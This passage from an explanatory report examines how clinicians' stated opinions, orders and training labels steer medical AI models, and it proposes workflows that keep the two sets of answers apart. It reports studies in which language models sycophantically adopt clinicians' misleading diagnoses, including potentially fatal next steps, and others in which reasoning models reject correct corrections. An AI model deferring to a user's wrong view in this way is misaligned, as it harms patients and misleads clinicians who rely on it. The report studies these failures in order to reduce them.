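The instructions reduced the average bias between groups, but moved individual answers further from the answers the model would have given without the information. The last row matters for software design because deleting a clinician's diagnosis from a case summary may achieve little if the original message remains earlier in the conversation.

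Removing the clinician's name from an opinion is not enough to stop a model from deferring to it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards an answer stated in the prompt, whether or not it is presented as the user's belief. The paper treats deference to users as one case of a general tendency to revise answers in response to context, and warns that suppressing it could make models less responsive to new information. Withholding the opinion prevents the shift without making the model less responsive to the patient's findings.

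### A protocol in which neither side sees the other's answer

The labels "AI-first" and "AI-second" combine two separate choices: whether the clinician answers before seeing the AI's opinion, and whether the AI answers without seeing the clinician's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the side that answered first did so without seeing the other's opinion.

| Workflow | Clinician answers unseen | AI answers unseen |
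|---|---|---|
| AI-first | No | Yes |
| AI-second, with the clinician's answer in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Separate answers, then comparison | Yes | Yes |

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models that conform readily, in which clinicians obtain the AI's differential before entering their own reasoning. This protects the AI's answer, but clinicians who have not yet written down a view may anchor on it. Software can protect both sides by keeping the two answers apart:

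1. The clinician enters the patient's history, findings and test results in one field, and a differential and next steps in another.
2. The software sends only the first field to the model, in a new call. A call is a single request to the model, and a new one should include no earlier conversation or stored memory.
3. The software locks both answers and logs them with the exact text that the model received.
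4. The clinician then sees the two answers side by side, with the agreements and disagreements marked.
5. The clinician can discuss the disagreements with the model and makes the final decision. The locked answers stay unchanged.

The order of the answers no longer matters, so the model can run while the clinician is still writing. The extra computing is usually one model call per case.

The software should withhold information automatically, so that this doesn't depend on the model or the clinician. Christian and Mazor told their models to disregard race and gender, and gave them a tool for consulting a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 used the tool in no more than 35% of cases, and its requests often still contained gendered pronouns. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians had to copy and paste the text themselves, and six of the 43 in the AI-second group did not follow the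 procedure in every case. Some pasted only the case, which would have accidentally kept the AI's analysis independent. Others did not start a new conversation for each patient.

The clinician should also see the locked answer itself, not a new reply in which the model has reconsidered it. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the answer of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models were more critical of posts seeking moral judgements or voicing unpopular opinions when they evaluated the posts independently. When they replied to the user, they tended to soften or withhold disagreement. A model that compares the locked answer with the clinician's might do the same. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4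 left out the synthesis in 10% of AI-second cases. Ordinary code is therefore a safer way to display the two answers.

A log lets the hospital check later whether an opinion reached the model and how often the model's disagreements were justified. The hospital should record the model's instructions as well as the case. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles that people assign to LLMs in decision-making and found that the choice of role can change a model's output on clinical cases. The hospital could also rerun some cases with the clinician's opinion included. Over many cases, the difference between the two sets of answers would show how much the protocol prevents clinicians' opinions from steering the model's answers.

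Clinicians can still enter observations missing from the record, as long as they leave out their diagnosis. The protocol still cannot guarantee that the AI's opinion is independent, because a clinician's suspicion influences which findings they write down, and the record may contain earlier clinicians' opinions.

### Which parts researchers have tested

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a procedure close to the protocol, with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group answered each difficult case first and then saw a "frozen" suggestion from GPT-5. They could not query the model live, so their answers presumably did not influence the suggestion.

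Physicians in the AI group included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 25.4% of answers before seeing the AI's suggestion and 57.5% after. The group without AI scored 37.2%. The AI group's first answers were much worse than the control group's, which is surprising in a randomised trial. The gap may be due to chance, but physicians may also put less effort into their first answer when they know advice is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group. If lower effort explains the gap, requiring clinicians to answer first protects their independence only when they take that answer seriously.

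The suggestions appeared to cause harm rarely. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, based on the other figures, the AI group gave roughly 265 answers, about 67 of them initially correct. The 69 must therefore be nearly all of the initially correct answers, including any for which GPT-5 was also right, so the risk when GPT-5 was wrong could be higher than one in 69.

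*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the comparison step. The researchers gave five LLMs 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online, so neither side saw the other's answers. A fixed rule then merged the ranked lists of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the rule gave more weight to more accurate sources.

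Merging one physician's list of diagnoses with one model's generally gave better results than either list alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Merging helped because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. An individual physician had listed the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases where a model left it out, and the models had listed it in 31–51% of the cases where a physician left it out.

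Physicians and models also agreed on a first choice less often when both were wrong than they did overall. Agreement between independent opinions is therefore better evidence of a correct answer in open-ended diagnosis than in a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers always match. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that physicians would catch. Also, a formula merged the physicians' and models' lists, whereas in practice a clinician has to decide which list to believe.

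These studies support having the clinician and the AI answer separately, then comparing their answers, but they do not show how much withholding the clinician's opinion from the AI adds. A trial could measure this by having all clinicians answer first and randomly varying whether the AI sees their answers.

### What clinicians lose by answering first

Protecting clinicians from the AI's influence also makes them less likely to benefit from the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists and an AI tool that analysed only the X-ray, so the radiologists could not influence it. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, and eight had to record provisional answers before seeing them.

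When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90% respectively. For the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, the effect of answering first depended on whether the AI was right.

| Accuracy of the radiologists | Saw the AI's results at once | Answered first |
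|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

At face value, seeing the AI's results at once raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong. On those figures, this would improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. This tool was right on 94% of all findings. The threshold is only a rough illustration, because the differences are small compared with their margins of error and the calculation treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad. Still, it suggests that answering first is most valuable on difficult cases, where the AI is wrong more often.

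The veterinary radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI had disagreed. In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, participants corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. That was still less than half, and the AI group's score of 57.5% remained far below the 77.1% that GPT-5 achieved alone. The nephrology participants had one difficult diagnosis to make per case, and most of their first answers were wrong. The radiologists had 33 judgements to make on every image and were usually right, so they had less reason to reconsider.

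Answering first may also make an AI tool less popular. The veterinary radiologists who answered first called the AI's advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who did not, although with so few participants this could be chance. Those who answered first also rated the tool lower for speed, even though both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's answer first and 688 when they saw it second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

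Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists whether they would want a colleague's opinion on each finding. When radiologists reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its results from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that clinicians who have already committed to an answer may dismiss a disagreement that ought to prompt another look. Displaying the AI's independent answer may therefore not be enough.

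### When several clinicians consult the same AI

Clinicians often ask each other for second opinions, which may become less independent if everyone consults the same AI. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 medical students with no experience of radiology judged whether lung nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous. Some saw an AI tool's predictions during a short training workshop, some while diagnosing, some at both stages and some at neither. The tool was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

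The students worked alone, but the researchers simulated committees by drawing three students from the same group and taking the majority answer. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were unrelated. A larger gap means members tended to be wrong about the same scans.

| AI predictions available | Average student | Committee | Committee if errors were unrelated | Cancers the committee missed |
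|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% | 18% |
| In training only | 71% | 73% | 80% | 23% |
| While diagnosing only | 75% | 83% | 85% | 22% |
| At both stages | 81% | 89% | 91% | 9% |

Sharing an AI while diagnosing narrowed the gap from 6 points to 2. Using it only in training widened the gap slightly, to 7 points, perhaps because the students had learned the same habits from the same examples. A second experiment with 240 other students gave similar results. Students who used the AI on their first 15 scans and then diagnosed 15 more without it had a gap of 3 points on the later scans, compared with 5 points for students who had never used it.

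The students did not converge on the AI's errors because they often recognised them. Those who used the AI only while diagnosing rejected 67% of its wrong predictions and 23% of its correct ones. If three students each independently accept a third of the AI's wrong predictions, a majority will repeat its mistake on about 26% of the scans it gets wrong. If they accepted wrong predictions as readily as correct ones, the figure would be 87%. Other clinicians may be closer to that higher figure. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated only about a fifth of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

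The gap is also an imperfect measure of independence, because people can make the same errors when they find the same scans difficult. The AI may have narrowed the gap by helping with those scans, without making the students' judgements more independent. Better accuracy also did not always mean fewer missed cancers. When committees had AI only while diagnosing, their false alarms fell from 42% of benign scans to 13%, but they missed slightly more cancers than committees without AI.

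Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with one another more than those who answered first. The first group scored 0.55 and the second 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the extra agreement may come from the shared advice. A clinician who wants a colleague's independent read should therefore ask for it before the colleague sees either the AI's answer or the clinician's own. Some breast screening programmes similarly keep their two readers' assessments separate.

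## Clinicians' judgements hidden in records and training labels

Even when an AI system isn't shown a clinician's stated diagnosis, the rest of the record can reveal it. An order for a CT scan of the lung arteries suggests that someone suspects a clot. So does a new prescription for a blood thinner, a referral letter asking the radiologist to rule out a clot, or the impression at the end of a note. An AI system can also reflect clinicians' opinions because of its training, if its developers trained it to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses.

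### A score that rises because someone ordered antibiotics

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals run software that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of it. Suppose such a model puts the risk at 5% for a patient with a mild fever and a fast pulse. In its training data, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics for 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis and for 15% of those who did not. An order was four times as common among patients who developed sepsis, so the model multiplies the odds by four when an order appears in the record. Its estimate for this patient then rises from 5% to 17%, although the patient's condition has not changed.

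Now suppose the clinician has missed the infection and orders nothing. Of the patients who developed sepsis, 40% had no order, compared with 85% of the others, so the model treats the missing order as evidence against sepsis and lowers its risk estimate to about 2%. The warning is therefore weakest when the clinician has overlooked the infection, which is when a second opinion would help most.

The AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, can hide this. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In this example, a score that depended only on whether someone had ordered antibiotics would have an AUROC of about 0.73, but only 0.5 if calculated before any orders.

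### Predicting outcomes from the hospital bill

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examined how well a model could perform with little more than a list of clinicians' actions. It distinguished data created by clinicians' decisions, such as a non-routine test order, from data that reflect the patient's body, such as the test's result. An order for troponin, a marker of heart damage, shows that a clinician is considering a heart attack, while the result helps show whether the patient is having one.

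The researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The version with the most inputs used demographics, details of the admission and the first day's billing charges. The charges list the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. This model's AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models with access to the full electronic record had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

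The similar scores do not prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions. Two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the two sets of patients came from different hospitals. Some charges also reflect how ill a patient obviously is, not just what a clinician suspects. But the billing model is still a useful benchmark. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should outperform it before anyone claims the model can guide decisions about individual patients. A model that falls short could still help managers plan beds and staffing, where it matters less if the forecast reflects clinicians' judgement.

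They also describe how such a model could mislead a clinician. Suppose a clinician orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model trained on orders may still report a high risk because the test was ordered. The clinician might then order more tests to find the reason for the high risk estimate, which reflects only their own earlier worry.

### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment begins

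Epic, which supplies record systems to many US hospitals, used antibiotics as an input to the first version of its sepsis model. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

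| Predictions included | AUROC, Epic model | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUROC, comparison model without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign of treatment, too | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The Epic model did no better than chance before clinicians acted. Losing the clues from clinicians' actions probably explains only part of its drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier in a stay the record also contains less information and the patient may be less ill. Kamran and colleagues' comparison model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, still fell by 0.09. More than half of the Epic model's 0.15 drop could therefore be due to predicting earlier with less data, although nursing scores also contain some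 human judgement.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the same version's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For correctly flagged cases, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

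*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version's inputs still include diagnoses, drugs given and procedures. A model can evidently use such data without depending on them for most of its accuracy, so hospitals need to test each model separately. They also need to know which version they have, because more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

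The new results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it was already sending alerts to clinicians during the study. An alert could prompt the orders that helped to define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

### What language models pick up from notes

Developers can find orders in a list, but a clinician's suspicion is harder to isolate in a clinical note. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes may reflect a decision before anyone formally carries it out.

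*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much easier a diagnosis becomes when the text comes from someone who already knows the answer. Four small open-weight LLMs chose among 50 diagnostic groups for the same 1,053 emergency admissions, using different versions of the text for each admission. One version contained information from triage, the first assessment on arrival, and the patient's earlier medical history. The others drew on the summary clinicians write when a patient leaves hospital.

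| Text the models read | Correct diagnosis | Correct after deletion of diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-written summary of the later record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses hardly changed the gaps between the versions. The remaining clues included symptom words such as "melena", the black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. An author who knows that the patient had a bleed may be more likely to mention melena, but a doctor could also have learned about it by questioning the patient on arrival. The database contains no doctor's notes from arrival, so the gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

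Notes written during a hospital stay often contain a working diagnosis that may be wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on pairs of notes, one correct and one containing an error. To get a pair right, a model had to accept the correct note and flag the other. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, and most models did worse. They often located the relevant passage but gave the same verdict on both notes. Deference to the note's author cannot fully explain this, since some models tended to report errors whether or not a note contained one.

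*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports more encouraging results from African primary care. An LLM reviewed clinicians' notes, including their diagnoses, and 94% of its responses offered new diagnostic insights. For a woman whose clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose, the model pointed out signs of anaemia in her blood results. A model can therefore add to a working diagnosis in the note, but these findings don't show whether it judged the clinician's own diagnosis independently.

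### When the training label is a clinician's opinion

Even if its inputs contain no clinicians' judgements, a model can learn those judgements from its labels, the answers it is trained to reproduce. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, but the radiologists whose reports supply the labels find only 70. If they miss the other 30 at random, the model may still learn to recognise such fractures from similar X-rays that were labelled correctly. If they consistently miss one type of fracture, the model will learn to call that type normal.

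Testing the model against the same radiologists' reports would not expose the problem. A model that copied all their errors would get a perfect score. A better model that found 90 of the fractures, including the 70 they had reported, would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

In a 2021 study summarised in slides from the National Academies, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues replaced the clinician's label with the patient's own report of pain. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis tend to report more pain than other patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade might miss something inside it. Researchers developed the standard grading system decades ago in white British populations.

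Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict each patient's pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 other patients, among whom Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than non-Black patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grade missed, and a network trained only to reproduce the grade would have been unlikely to learn them.

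The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which features it used. They estimated that using its score to select candidates for knee replacement would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

Many sepsis models learn from labels that depend on clinicians' orders. These labels use the Sepsis-3 definition, which in practice counts an infection as suspected only when clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read vignettes of eight real cases and recommended when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. A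 model that warned three hours before the patient met the definition would still be four hours later than the clinicians' average recommendation.

### Removing clinicians' judgement from the inputs

Developers can start by giving a model only information available at the time of the prediction. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, yet Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 37 of 92 studies predicting events during the same admission used these codes as inputs. Their own model predicted death in hospital from the codes alone with an AUROC of 0.976, helped by codes such as "brain death". They recommend selecting data by when the record system stored each item.

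Limiting a model's inputs to information available when it runs removes hindsight. But as Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, an order already visible at that time can still reveal what the clinician thinks. A stricter approach stops the inputs at the first sign that a clinician has acted. This also discards later test results, which may be the best evidence about the patient. The remaining data can still reflect the clinician's suspicions, because a worried clinician may check the patient's blood pressure more often before ordering anything.

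Another option is to delete orders and impressions but keep the findings. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* removed the diagnoses from admission, imaging and pathology records but kept the descriptions of what the images and samples showed. Findings and opinions are not always easy to separate. Deleting "enlarging nodule, probably cancer", for example, would remove the opinion that the nodule is cancer but also the finding that it is growing. The remaining descriptions also reflect what the specialist thought worth mentioning.

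How developers remove text also matters. When Zhu, Li and Mao replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a simple text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5% because the placeholder itself had become a clue. Deleting the terms outright did not have this effect.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest a way to use clinicians' actions without hiding them. A hospital could run one model on the actions and another on the raw scan, then investigate when they disagree. If the clinician's actions after a lung scan imply a low risk but the image model predicts a high one, either the clinician has missed something or the image model is wrong. This comparison only works if the image model was trained on something other than clinicians' readings of similar scans.

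### Testing on unrecognised cases and training on outcomes

Kamran and colleagues showed how to score a model only on predictions made before clinicians recognise a problem. The result depends on what counts as recognition. In their data, the Epic model's AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids and 0.53 for those made before a blood culture. Some orders are routine screening, which makes recognition seem earlier than it was, while a suspicion that nobody writes down makes it seem later. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several definitions. They also warn that the cut-off changes which patients and predictions the test includes, so a fall in accuracy does not directly measure how much a model relied on clinicians.

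Yang and colleagues propose an independent check for developers who claim that a model recognises a change before clinicians do. For example, reviewers might see only the observations, drain output and laboratory results available by 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and judge whether the patient's recovery was already abnormal. This still relies on clinicians' opinions, but the reviewers form theirs without knowing the outcome.

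Training on later outcomes or test results avoids using an opinion as the label. For conditions such as anaemia, a laboratory value can replace the diagnosis code. The code may be missing, and *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that it may record a condition that clinicians only considered. But good outcome data can be scarce. The National Academies slides note that X-rays with radiologists' interpretations are much easier to find than X-rays with patients' reports of pain. Treatment can also change the outcome. If prompt antibiotics save most patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, a model trained on deaths may learn that the pattern is harmless.

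Test results are also flawed as labels because they exist only for patients whom someone chose to test. For example, suppose one group of 500 patients has typical symptoms of an infection, another 500 have unusual symptoms, and 50 patients in each group are infected. Clinicians test 45 of the infected patients in the first group but only 15 in the second. If developers count everyone without a positive test as healthy, the infection rates appear to be 9% and 3% instead of 10% in both groups, and the model learns that patients with unusual symptoms have a third of the risk. Training only on tested patients avoids these false labels, but the model then learns little about patients whom clinicians rarely test.

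The same problem limits what the results for Epic's second version can show. Wong and colleagues could count sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. Their study shows that the model can flag patients before clinicians act, but not whether it would find patients whose sepsis clinicians never recognise. To find out, a hospital would have to test some patients whom clinicians see no reason to test, ideally chosen at random, and most of those tests would be negative.

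## Prompts, reasoning effort and repeated sampling

Software cannot always keep the clinician's opinion from the model. A clinician may mention a suspected diagnosis while asking a question, or argue with the answer afterwards. Without retraining the model, the hospital can still change the model's instructions, how much it reasons before answering and how many times the software runs each case.

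### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues had already told every model not to mimic the clinician, with limited success. They then tried three stronger measures on GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash at its low reasoning setting:

- **Inexperienced clinician:** the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, describes the user as inexperienced and "highly prone to making mistakes".
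- **Stated uncertainty:** a message in the clinician's name, placed before the clinician's opinion, admits to low confidence and possible errors.
- **Both together.**

Without these measures, the misleading input lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1% for GPT-5, from 70.5% to 67.3% for Claude and from 76.6% to 73.7% for Gemini. All three measures reversed the drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. Claude's share also recovered, reaching 73.0% with stated uncertainty and 73.6% with both measures. The measures did less to move the correct diagnosis to the top of the list. Claude ranked it first in 35.9% of runs without them and 40.3–43.0% with them, while GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all.

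In the paper's supplement, the sample prompt that combines stated uncertainty with misleading input contains the expert's list, which includes the correct diagnosis. This is probably a misprint, because Claude included the correct diagnosis about 90% of the time when given the expert's list but 73% of the time in this condition, which suggests that the experiment did use the misleading list.

None of the measures reduced the large benefit of the expert's input, but Lopez and colleagues checked this only for diagnoses. For next steps, they counted how many harmful suggestions the models still repeated but not how many of the expert's helpful ones they kept, so a model that ignored all of the clinician's next steps would have done well.

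The measures were also least effective against the most dangerous suggestions. Without them, GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs. With them, it repeated 10 to 14, depending on the measure. The rise to 14 may be chance, but the prompts evidently gave GPT-5 no dependable protection at this level of harm. This may be because GPT-5 would have recommended some of these steps even without the clinician's suggestion, in which case relying less on the clinician would not remove them. Claude did better, repeating at most 18% of the steps at any level of harm.

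### When the clinician is actually confident

If software adds the statement of uncertainty to every message, it will often misrepresent the clinician. A physician who has just felt a rigid abdomen may have good reason to be sure, but the model would receive a message saying the physician is unsure. The hospital's log would also record doubt that the clinician never expressed.

Telling a model that every user is inexperienced may also make it reject good advice. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, even correct answers could lower a model's accuracy when the prompt attributed them to a medical student or to a physician with a poor record. Lopez and colleagues saw no such loss, perhaps because a differential diagnosis can include both the clinician's suggestions and the model's own, while an exam question allows only one answer.

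Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag when they are uncertain and pass those flags to the model. This would be honest, but it would not protect patients whose clinician is confident and wrong. Their experiment also cannot show how well real flags would work, because it put the same statement of uncertainty before both good and bad opinions. The statement also asked the model for an unbiased analysis, so any benefit may not have come from the admission of doubt.

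A truthful alternative is to warn the model about opinions in general. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an "anti-anchoring" prompt for a model that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of needing ventilation. The prompt includes a warning that the previous assessment may be inaccurate, outdated or overconfident, and is not evidence about the patient's current state. That assessment came from a model, but the same warning would be true of any clinician's opinion. A hospital would need to test whether the warning works as well as the invented admission of doubt.

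### Keeping the steps that most runs repeat

A harmful suggestion that a model repeats in one run may be missing from the next. Lopez and colleagues used this variation to build a majority filter:

1. Send the same case and clinician's input to the model 20 times, in separate calls.
2. Count how many of the 20 answers recommend each next step.
3. Keep the steps that appear in more than half of the answers, which means at least 11.
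4. Drop the rest.

If a step has probability *p* of appearing in any one run, and the runs vary independently, the filter keeps it with probability

P(kept) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 20 runs.

| Chance of appearing in one run | Chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs | Chance that the filter keeps it |
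|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 41% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The filter therefore removes suggestions the model makes occasionally and keeps those it makes most of the time. If the clinician's input leads the model to recommend a harmful drug in nine runs out of ten, running the case 20 times only makes the error look better supported. All 20 runs come from one model that was given the clinician's opinion, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 20 doctors who assessed the patient separately.

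The next table shows the results averaged over all 21 configurations, without the special prompts. The number of steps at each level of harm is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Potential harm | Steps tested | Repeated in at least one run | Kept by the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
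| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

In 10 of the 21 configurations, the filter removed every step that could cause death. It worked worst for the models that copied most. GPT-4o still repeated 8 of the 27 steps and Llama 3.3 repeated 9, and these two models accounted for more than half of the repeated steps that remained across all configurations.

These reductions probably overstate what a hospital would gain. The baseline counts every step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, but a hospital without the filter would run the case only once. The steps that the filter keeps appeared in 55–100% of runs, and those it removes appeared in 5–50%. A single answer would therefore have repeated, on average, between 4% and 19% of the steps that could cause death, compared with 5.3% after filtering. Relative to a single answer, the filter removes between none and about 70% of these steps.

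The filter also removes good advice. Of 214 helpful next steps the expert suggested, it kept 73.1% on average and removed 20.5%. The models never repeated the other 6.4%. GPT-4o kept 95.8% of the helpful steps, while the Gemini models, which copied least, kept 51–55%.

However, the expert had already thought of all these steps. In a second opinion, losing an idea that the clinician has missed would be more serious, and the filter would discard any such idea that the model produces in only a few runs. Software could list these ideas separately for the clinician to consider, but the list would also include the rarer harmful suggestions.

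Lopez and colleagues' data also show the combined effect of the filter and the special prompts for the three models tested with those prompts. The figures below are the average share of harmful steps that remained.

| Potential harm | Neither | Prompts only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
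| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The combination worked much better than either measure alone, except for steps that could cause death. For those steps, 3.7% is only one step per model, so the difference between 3.7% and 2.9% means little.

Building the filter into a product would be harder than testing it. Lopez and colleagues had a list of the clinician's steps and used GPT-5.1 to check each answer for those steps. Without such a list, a hospital's software would have to recognise that "chest CT" and "CT of the thorax" are the same step. If it counted them separately, both might miss the threshold. Each case would also need 20 times as much computing, although the calls can run in parallel.

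### More reasoning before the answer

Many models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and hospitals can often set how much they do this. Lopez and colleagues found that the misleading clinician's input lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Reasoning also raised its accuracy without any clinician's input, from 75.5% to about 82.5%, with little difference between the medium and high settings. With the misleading input, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B lost 3.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the ordinary version.

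Other model families showed no such pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no steady improvement as its reasoning allowance grew. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 3 points without extended reasoning and about 5 with the smallest allowance, so a little reasoning may be no better than none. Gemini 3 Pro showed no measurable loss at either of its settings, so it had almost no room to improve.

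More reasoning can also make a model harder to correct. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis and then had a clinician argue against it. If the model was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. If it was wrong, the clinician argued for the correct one. The second test measures corrigibility, which here means the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when given a correct argument. (In AI safety, the word usually refers to accepting shutdown or modification.)

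| Model | Resilience | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 54.3% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 93.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary version | 25.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 93.4% | 11.9% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5 rejected almost three-quarters of the correct arguments. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is right when it and the clinician disagree. If that share is *m*, high reasoning gives more correct final answers only when

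0.938*m* + 0.263(1 − *m*) > 0.543*m* + 0.864(1 − *m*),

which requires *m* to be above about 60%. A model that is right in only half of its disagreements would do better, by this measure, without reasoning.

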